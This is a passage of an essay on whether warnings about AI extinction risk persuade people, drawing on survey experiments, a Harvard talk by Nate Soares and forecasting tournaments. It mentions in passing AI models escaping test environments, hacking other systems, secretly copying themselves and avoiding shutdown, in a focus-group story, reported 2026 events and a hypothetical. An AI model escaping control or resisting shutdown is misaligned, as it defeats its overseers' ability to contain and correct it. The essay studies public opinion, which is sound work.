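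A May 2024 experiment also found that a warning about AI changed beliefs more than policy views. Americans read a 405-word mock news article about AI's potential harms to jobs, health care, public safety and education, while a control group read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. An article of similar length about AI's benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive.

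That experiment probably overstates the effects. The researchers removed readers who had spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. This left 877 readers of the negative article and 1,330 people in the control group. If the two groups started out equal in size, the researchers removed about a third of the readers, and those who remained were presumably more patient than the control group.

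The next table divides each change by the length of its scale to make the main results roughly comparable. The scales measure different things, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Message | What people rated | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines on extinction (Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024) | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | 7% |
| One argument for AI risk (AI Impacts) | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 | 1% |
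| One news item, no control group (Existential Risk Observatory) | Chance of extinction | +4 to +11 | 4–11% |
| Article on AI's general harms, May 2024 | Effect of AI on daily life | −0.80 | 13% |
| The same article | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | 4% |
| Text on electricity use (Brodeur and colleagues) | Effect of AI on the environment | −29 | 15% |
| The same text | Support for environmental regulation | +5 | 3% |

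The largest changes are in beliefs that the message addressed directly. People may have had no opinion about AI's electricity use until they read a figure for it, and then based their opinion mostly on that figure. Support for regulation was already high, so many people had less reason to change their minds about it. A person can also accept that AI uses too much electricity without trusting the government to do anything about it.

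Very short messages do even less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from before ChatGPT, compared a sentence presenting AI as social progress with one presenting it as a Pandora's box and mentioning the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the optimistic sentence, 55% among those who read the pessimistic one, and 58% among those who read neither. The experiment also varied the pictures, but images of menacing film robots made no difference.

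### When people have heard it before

Every experiment on AI messages described so far took place before the warnings of September 2026, but many participants had already encountered earlier warnings. This pretreatment affects how to read the results.

Suppose the first warning someone hears raises their estimate of the danger by 10 points, and a later one adds 2. In a country where nobody has heard a warning, an experiment would find an average effect of 10 points. If 70% of people have already heard one, the same experiment would find 4.4 points (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2). A researcher might conclude that warnings have little effect, even though most people's estimates had already risen by 10 points before the experiment. But 4.4 would be the right figure for a campaigner deciding whether to send everyone a leaflet.

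There is little sign in the early experiments that messages lost their effect as people became more aware of AI. In the Existential Risk Observatory's first round, in December 2022, the average estimate of the risk rose by 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, after ChatGPT and the first open letter, seven items raised it by about 7.6 points on average, even though at least 80% of participants knew of ChatGPT by then. The two rounds used different items, so the comparison is rough. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had nearly the same effect in June 2024 as in February.

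The effects may be different now. In April 2023, about one person in eight named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction, compared with about one in three in 2026. Results from long projects are also hard to date. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans that tested ways to talk about AI's social effects. The tests ran from December 2022 to August 2024, so a wording that did well at the start was tested on people who had heard far less about AI.

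### Extinction, or jobs and children

These experiments are relevant to the dispute about what campaigners should say. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted campaigners to talk less about extinction, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they can't. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds far-fetched to them. They also pay most attention to things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with an unprecedented event.

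Films about nuclear war did change opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, broadcast in 1983, with raising the issue's importance. They argue that the danger wasn't abstract to its viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom could remember the Second World War.

To test which messages people would act on, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each message came up about three times per person. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

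Messages about jobs ranked first. The three messages about children also did well, and their results were the most consistent from one message to another. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measures which messages people prefer, not which ones change their minds. For example, a message about AI taking jobs might raise the share of people worried about that from 80% to 81%, while a message about extinction raises worry about extinction from 40% to 46%. Most people might well call the jobs message more compelling, and many of them may have believed it already, but the extinction message would have persuaded six times as many.

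Other evidence suggests that people do not reject frightening messages about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which argued that the only way to deal with the threat was to shut AI down, raised estimates by 11 points, the most of the Observatory's seven items. Johanna's frightening article raised people's sense of risk more than the hopeful one did. A blunt warning can evidently make people think extinction is more likely, at least for a few minutes.

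Trippenbach and colleagues could accept all of this and still be right, because they aim to get people to sign petitions and contact their representatives. As the polling showed, many voters think extinction is likely but vote on other issues. A preference test is at least relevant to that aim, though it measures what people say would move them to act, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone did. Their focus groups also gave them reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

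Worry about jobs or children may not lead to policies that reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over everyday harms to produce demand for broader controls on AI. Some evidence suggests that concern spreads from one harm to another. Brodeur and colleagues' text on electricity made people gloomier about AI and humanity, and in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of present harms. But a law that keeps chatbots away from children would not stop a company from training a system it couldn't control, so campaigners who care mostly about extinction could win public support and still not get the law they need.

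Some recent advice is to use both messages in order. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to react to messages as they listened. The most effective story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. It went on to future catastrophes, including AI threatening humans by itself, and ended with what governments could do. This order may answer the complaint that extinction is too abstract, because each step makes the next easier to imagine. But a dial measures approval from moment to moment, and a focus group has no control group, so a randomised test of the whole story against its separate parts would be stronger evidence.

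### How long the change lasts

Researchers took almost all of these measurements minutes after people read the message. Research on political advertising gives reason to expect the effects to fade. In the opening months of the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*) randomized when about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the incumbent started in different parts of the state. They also randomized the amount of television advertising.

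The heaviest advertising moved opinion by about 5 points. In a state with 14 million voters, that is about 700,000 people, and the adverts cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each persuaded voter. The effect had vanished within a week of the adverts ending, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

The effects of conversations may last longer than those of adverts. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reported experiments in which chatbots argued for political positions. A month later, about half of the effect remained among participants in Britain and a third among those in the United States. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that finding any effect after a month was comparatively rare in social science.

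If the effects of AI warnings fade at the American rate, campaigners need to keep repeating them. Suppose a person hears a warning every month, each warning adds 6 points to their estimate of the danger, and a third of any increase survives each month. After several months, their estimate will be about 9 points above its starting level just after each warning and 3 points above it just before the next. If half survives each month, those figures will be 12 and 6. These calculations assume that each warning works as well as the first, which is unlikely if people get used to them.

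None of the researchers who tested AI messages seems to have followed up with the same people weeks later. The Observatory said it had measured only short-term effects and called for longer studies, and Brodeur and colleagues left the question of durability to future research. This gap is serious but inexpensive to fill, because an experiment that recruits people through Prolific, as several of these did, can invite them back a month later.

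National concern about AI has lasted longer than these experiments would suggest. Most of the rise that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023 remained in 2024. Repeated stories about AI may explain some of this. People also kept encountering AI at work and at home, which may have done more to sustain their concern than any warning.

### Outside the survey

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

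Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact changed voters' choices in only two situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, campaigns contacted people long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded. The experiments on AI messages resemble the second situation, since researchers measured opinions immediately, in people who had no decision to make.

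The comparison is imperfect, because voters in a general election already have party loyalties and have usually heard a good deal about both candidates. Many people have nothing comparable to guide them on the chance of extinction from AI, so a warning may change their opinions more. But nobody seems to have run a field experiment that sends warnings about AI to randomly chosen households, so the size of any effect in everyday life remains a guess.

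Recent work on chatbots shows how much attention could matter. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds. The quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

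The quiet version may have failed because the subject rarely came up, or because people took little notice when it did. Either explanation would also apply to someone who scrolls past a post about AI risk or half-hears a news item about it. In most experiments on AI warnings, as in the open conversation, people sat down and gave the message their attention. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate how dangerous persuasive chatbots are, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have that conversation. The same reasoning suggests that experiments on AI warnings overstate how far the warnings move the public.

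People may also turn down a conversation when they know it is meant to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people found contact meant to persuade less acceptable than contact meant to inform. They saw persuasive contact as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. In Britain, they were also less willing to take part. A leaflet that offers to explain what AI companies are building may therefore hold readers' attention longer than one that opens by asking them to help stop those companies.

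## Whether newcomers move more than people who know the arguments

A warning that raises the average estimate of the danger by a few points may have moved everyone slightly, or moved newcomers a lot and everyone else not at all. Premise 3 predicts that newcomers move more. Most experiments on AI warnings report only averages, so the most direct evidence comes from one evening at Harvard University.

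### The Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares summarised the case from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

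Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the talk. Their main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered before and 113 after, and the researchers could match the two answers for 89.

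Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The second form also included a question about how much people had heard or read about the arguments before that day.

| Heard or read beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
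| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The one person missing from the table had heard nothing at all, and the totals imply that this person's estimate went up.

All nine people in the top row who changed their answer raised it. If a change were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 512. Both experts who changed their answer lowered it, which would happen one time in four on the same assumption, so the fall among experts may well be luck.

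The table supports a slightly different claim from premise 3. People who had heard a moderate amount moved almost as far as people who had heard a little, while those who had heard a great deal moved much less. The evening is decent evidence that well-read people mostly don't change their minds, but weaker evidence about beginners, because only 16 of the 89 had heard a little or nothing.

### Familiarity and the first answer

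People's first estimates did not significantly predict who changed their answer. The results fit better with the idea that people accept warnings that are new to them than with the idea that they accept warnings they already lean towards. If people accepted warnings because they already leaned that way, the worried should have moved up and the doubtful should have stayed put. The audience included plenty of doubters, since 43% of the matched group began below 40%.

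They also make it less likely that experts simply had little room to move. Someone who starts above 95% can't go any higher on this form, so experts who arrived at 90% could have risen only slightly. But familiarity was not significantly related to people's first estimates either. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because if five of ten experts started in the bottom range and five in the top, their average would be 50%, but the top five could not go higher.

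With only 89 people, the study could reliably detect correlations of about 0.3 or stronger. The correlation between familiarity and movement was −0.38, which is strong enough to detect, but a weaker effect of people's first estimates could have gone undetected.

By the end of the evening, people who knew the arguments well gave lower estimates than newcomers. If the arguments persuade whoever learns them, people who had known them for years should have arrived more worried than newcomers, but there was no clear sign that they had. The newcomers may have overshot, in which case their estimates would fall again over the following months as they heard counterarguments. Kestin and Soares didn't follow up with them.

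### What else could have produced the pattern

The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, their median answer was already in the 40–60% range, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%. Newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are presumably more open to the idea of extinction from AI than those who don't, and the study can't show how people who stayed away would have reacted.

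A more serious problem is that the familiarity question came after the talk, which could create the pattern by itself. Suppose two people had read the same three newspaper articles about AI risk. The talk startles one, who decides that she had known only a little. The other finds it unconvincing and says he had already heard a great deal of it. In the table, she is a newcomer who moved and he is a well-read person who didn't, although they started with the same knowledge.

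The study also had no comparison group. Random inconsistency can't explain the newcomers' answers, since it would have lowered some of them. Social pressure could explain them, because a newcomer with little confidence in her own estimate has more reason to go along with the speaker and the audience. People who knew a little became more confident in their estimates by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign of real learning, though a persuasive event might also make people feel surer.

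Forty of the 129 people who filled in the first form have no matching second form. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the remaining group would look more persuadable than the whole audience was. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and the other shared the stage with him. The researchers list most of these weaknesses, but some of their choices follow the results closely. For example, they tested for a rise in every group except the experts, for whom they tested for a fall. For these reasons, the direction of the pattern deserves more trust than its size.

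### Why a well-informed person should move less

Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of how to revise a belief in light of evidence, predicts a pattern like this even if the experts aren't stubborn.

One way to picture the account is to treat a belief as a pile of past observations, each pointing either to danger or to safety. Someone with *n* observations, a share *p* of which point to danger, puts the probability of danger at *p*. A message then adds *m* more observations, a share *q* of which point to danger. The new estimate is the share of the whole pile that points to danger:

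new estimate = (*n* × *p* + *m* × *q*) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Suppose a talk is worth five observations, all pointing to danger. A newcomer whose belief rests on five evenly split observations starts at 0.50. Afterwards, 7.5 of her ten observations point to danger, so she moves to 0.75. Now imagine someone who has read as much as Joan, the well-read sceptic, but is evenly torn. His belief rests on 50 observations and also starts at 0.50. Afterwards, 30 of his 55 observations point to danger, so he moves only to about 0.55, even though he gave the talk the same weight as the newcomer did.

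The formula can also be used to estimate how much evidence people in the Harvard results already had. If everyone started at about 50% and the evening was worth five observations pointing to danger, the average changes imply that existing beliefs were worth about 16 observations for people who had heard a little, 20 for those who had heard a moderate amount, and about 78 for those who had heard a great deal. The choice of five is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the ratios between groups. On this account, people who had heard a great deal had about five times as much evidence as people who had heard a little.

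Some of the Harvard results fit the account badly. In the formula, a message pulls people towards *q*, so those who start furthest from it should move most. With beliefs worth five observations, a person who starts at 10% should move to 55%, while one who starts at 90% should move only to 95%. Kestin and Soares found no such relationship. Perhaps the doubters in the hall held their views more firmly or trusted Soares less, but the simple version of the account doesn't include those assumptions.

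The account also cannot explain a fall among experts, unless they found the evening reassuring on balance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections Kestin raised. Only two people changed their answers, so the fall may be due to chance.

The answer ranges probably exaggerated the gradient as well. In the example, the newcomer moves five times as far as the torn reader. The torn reader moves from 50% to 55% and stays inside the 40–60% range, so the survey records no change. The newcomer reaches 75%, which the survey records as a rise of 20 points.

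Familiarity is also a poor proxy for *n*. Walter has read nothing but has a very large *n*. Ines has read so much that, by the formula, her views should barely change. She keeps changing her mind, so she must be giving each new article more weight than it deserves.

### Already counted, or already answered

People who know the arguments might also stay unmoved for other reasons. They may have changed their minds years ago, which is another case of pretreatment. Someone who has read the book and taken its case into account should not count the same case again when the author repeats it in a talk, so the talk gives that person no new evidence, however much it gives a stranger. Alternatively, they may know the standard replies. A well-read listener who hears that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off weighs the argument against the objections, while a newcomer has only the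 argument to go on.

The Harvard survey can't tell these explanations apart, but they lead to different predictions.

| Why familiar people stay put | If they hear an argument that is new to them | What happens to persuaded newcomers later |
|---|---|---|
| They hold a lot of evidence already | They move a little | They become harder to move in any direction |
| They have already counted this argument | They move as much as a newcomer would | They stay where the argument put them |
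| They know the replies | They move if they know no reply to it | They drift back as they hear the replies |

If informed people have already taken the argument into account, campaigners won't move them with another talk, but new evidence could move them a good deal. If newcomers move only because they haven't heard the counterarguments, campaigners may be counting people as persuaded who will change their minds back within months.

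### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with firm, reasoned views on AI risk and given them time to persuade each other. The first time was a tournament from June to October 2022 that also covered nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events.

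Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged expert teams with superforecaster teams for another round. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that people typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organisers paid cash prizes for explanations that teammates found useful, so everybody had a reason to argue well.

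Few people in the tournament changed their minds. Ezra Karger, who helped run it, gave the figures for AI in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. Karger was reluctant to put much weight on the drop in the experts' estimate, because they may have been responding to the news rather than the debate.

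He also said that some of the arguments went in circles. An expert would base a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other. They thought this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, and less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk of being proved wrong. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. But careful Bayesians may also move little if their beliefs already rest on a lot of evidence, so the lack of movement alone can't show that participants were protecting their opinions.

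Another explanation is that the debate was poor. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants said that the work was exhausting and that written comments were a bad way to discuss such complicated disagreements. One said he had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

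Scott Alexander objected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. If he was right, many of the superforecasters were newcomers, and premise 3 implies that they should have raised their estimates when they met experts who feared extinction. Instead, their median fell slightly.

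### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute designed its next project partly to answer this criticism. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. They read introductory material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

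The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, so the sceptics were not newcomers by the end. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one of the six mentioned a point that sounds like the sceptics' argument, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

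The table compares these movements with the Harvard newcomers' as changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds make the comparison fairer because a person who starts at 0.1% can't fall by five percentage points. A figure of 1 means no change, 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved.

| Group | Estimate before | Estimate after | Odds multiplied by |
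|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.76 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 6% | 3% | 0.48 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Worried participants, 2023 | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Harvard, heard a little (if they began at 50%) | 50% | 62% | 1.6 |

On this scale, the AI experts of 2022 moved furthest, though they presumably knew the subject best. That fits poorly with premise 3. The comparison is loose because the experts had four months rather than one evening, the figures for the forecasters are medians, and the high dropout rate may have changed who was in the expert group. Still, the informed people in the table did move somewhat, and in the tournament the people who had been most worried about AI moved towards the sceptics.

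In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to a demonstration. If an independent evaluator found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold rise is far more than 80 hours of argument achieved. It suggests that the sceptics were open to changing their minds, but not in response to familiar kinds of argument. It would be worth asking the same people again after the heavily reported escapes of AI systems in the summer of 2026.

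The sceptics also had a firm starting point that wasn't about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they tended to assume the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. So a person can be new to the arguments about AI and still have a settled view that shapes their reaction. This would explain why the superforecasters of 2022 didn't behave like newcomers, even if Alexander was right that they were new to the arguments.

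Having a settled view didn't make the forecasters right, either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check of the 2022 predictions, found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasters' accuracy on such short-run questions had no clear relationship with how much they worried about the long run.

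### Newcomers also move the other way

Karger described another finding that should make campaigners cautious about celebrating when newcomers change their estimates. The institute asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. The researchers then showed them a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million.

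The list contained no argument about AI, yet it cut the estimate about 600,000-fold. When the researchers removed the lowest entries, they found that some people had simply been choosing the lowest number on the list. Karger wasn't sure whether those people were bad at judging small probabilities or just meant that the risk seemed tiny.

A newcomer's estimate is easy to shift. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less affected, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The researchers hadn't tested this. If the employee is right, premise 3 is true but less significant, because newcomers would move more in response to almost anything, including a warning.

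### What AI experts know about the arguments

People who work on AI don't necessarily know the arguments about its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same useful things, such as staying switched on. Of those surveyed, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

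Experts who knew the idea were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The other results showed the same pattern. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the literature, not because they reject it.

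Field's survey can't establish that familiarity with AI safety makes people more worried about AI. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so concern may lead to familiarity. The sample also included safety researchers, about 9% of respondents, most of whom Field had met through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everybody else, by about 1.7 points on the five-point question about whether people overstate the risks. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, this group alone would produce a correlation of almost −0.2 between familiarity and thinking the risks are overstated, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%.

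The questions may also have measured vocabulary more than knowledge. Although most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the theory predicts. People can come across the idea in a film or a conversation without learning its name. They would count as newcomers in Field's survey, but might be surprisingly hard to persuade with a talk about it.

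Field also ran a small experiment that tested more directly how experts respond to the arguments. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and an emotive account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose very slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the warnings didn't clearly raise concern more than the magazine article did.

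Field took this as a sign that people have coherent worldviews and resist changing them. But if experts were sceptical mainly because they hadn't met the arguments, a clear passage from a respected textbook author should have moved them, so the result counts somewhat against his suggestion about unfamiliarity. A reading of under five minutes may just be too short. A more basic problem is that only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a few minutes of reading.

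### How many people a proper test needs

A trial registered in 2026 gives an example of how many people it takes to compare effects on two groups. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) planned to have some people reflect on their economic identity, some on their cultural identity and some on neither, then compare their opinions on AI and which charities they would support. With 600 people, 200 in each condition, Wang could expect to detect a difference between two conditions of at least 0.28 standard deviations. To detect that the reflection affected two groups of equal size differently, the effects would have to differ by at least 0.56 standard deviations. With 800 people, these minimums were 0.24 and 0.49.

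The doubling comes from two sources. Splitting each condition in half leaves 100 people per cell instead of 200, which makes each estimate about 1.4 times as uncertain. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's multiplies the uncertainty by about 1.4 again. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so Wang would need about 2,400 people to detect a gap of 0.28 between groups.

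Real gaps are likely to be smaller than that. Suppose a warning moves newcomers by 0.25 standard deviations and everyone else by 0.15. If newcomers made up half the sample, the average effect would be 0.2, and a trial with one message and one control group would need about 800 people to detect it. Detecting the gap between newcomers and everyone else would take about 12,500. But in the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, only 19% of American adults said they knew hardly anything about AI. With that share of newcomers, the trial would need about 20,000 people to detect the gap. None of the experiments on AI warnings came close to that size, so a study that finds no difference between newcomers and others is usually weak evidence that there is none.

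Kestin and Soares could find a pattern among 89 people because the gap they measured was large and because they compared each person with themselves. This removes the stable differences between people, which account for most of the uncertainty in a comparison between groups. A randomised trial can gain the same advantage by first asking everyone for an estimate. If the first and second answers correlated at 0.8, the required sample would fall from 20,000 to a little over 7,000. That would be expensive but within a large polling budget, and researchers could reduce the number further by recruiting equal numbers of newcomers and people who know the arguments.

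Even a large trial might find a gap between newcomers and well-read people that has nothing to do with familiarity, because the two groups also differ in education, income and age. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of newcomers the basic arguments about AI risk, wait a month, and then show everyone a warning. Some people would see a warning that repeated those arguments, and others would see one that made a new argument. If the people who had already met the arguments changed their views less than the other half only when the warning repeated them, they had probably already taken those arguments into account. If they also changed their views less in response to the new argument, a month's familiarity would have made their views firmer.

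## Whether people with opposed views reject the same evidence

Premise 5 is that people with settled views resist opposing messages they encounter. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment about the death penalty.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 48 Stanford undergraduates two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The researchers had picked the students from a group of 151 for their strong, consistent views. Half supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The students read each study's result, then its method and some criticisms, and rated how convincing the study was on a scale from −8 to 8.

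| Average rating | Students for the death penalty | Students against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study finding that it doesn't | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports one's prior view.

The researchers also asked the students how far their views had changed. Supporters said they had become 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against it. The same two studies had apparently moved the two sides further apart.

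A less famous finding from the same experiment is that students on both sides said they had moved toward a study's result when they had read only that result, without the method or the criticisms. The two sides diverged after they read the details, which gave each side something to object to.

### Ratings and movement

The students reported how much their own views had changed, which people are bad at judging. The Americans who said that a three-minute text had made them more concerned about AI probably judged it badly too. A supporter of the death penalty who says "I'm more in favour now" may just be saying which side he is on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarisation in the changes that people reported. According to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), no repeat of the experiment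 has found it by comparing the views people gave before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that mixed evidence does move people from a moderate view to an extreme one, but infrequently. It separated this from moving from no view to a moderate one, which it called "articulating a position".

The original experiment also had no control group. Every student saw both studies, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of writing essays about the death penalty.

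Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed both problems. They recruited 686 people online, almost all with clear views on the death penalty, and randomly assigned them two reports to read. Each report favoured the death penalty, counted against it or found no clear pattern, and people could get any combination. They were asked for their views before and after reading.

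In an exact repeat of the 1979 experiment, 118 of the participants read one report on each side, and the results were almost the same. Supporters of the death penalty rated the favourable report at 4.0 for how convincing it was and the unfavourable one at −0.1. When asked, they said they had become more supportive. But across the whole experiment, each unfavourable report lowered supporters' backing for the death penalty by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, while the favourable reports barely changed it.

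This is partly because supporters began near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Still, people can evidently rate a piece of evidence as weak and shift their views because of it anyway. A sceptic who calls a talk on AI risk feeble may have raised her estimate of the risk slightly, and a feedback form wouldn't show it.

### Three kinds of resistance

"Resist" could mean that people with settled views change their minds less than others, not at all, or in the wrong direction. Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI system secretly copied itself onto another company's computers. People who already fear AI raise their estimate of the danger from 60% to 65%. Sceptics start at 5%, so the two camps were 55 points apart before the report.

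| How sceptics respond | Their new estimate | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| They move less | 8% | 57 points |
| They don't move | 5% | 60 points |
| They move the wrong way | 3% | 62 points |

The gap widens in all three cases, so a widening gap doesn't prove that anyone moved the wrong way. Whether the sceptics moved less than the worried depends on the scale. The sceptics who reach 8% have moved three percentage points and the worried have moved five, but the sceptics' odds have risen by about two-thirds and the odds of the worried by only a quarter.

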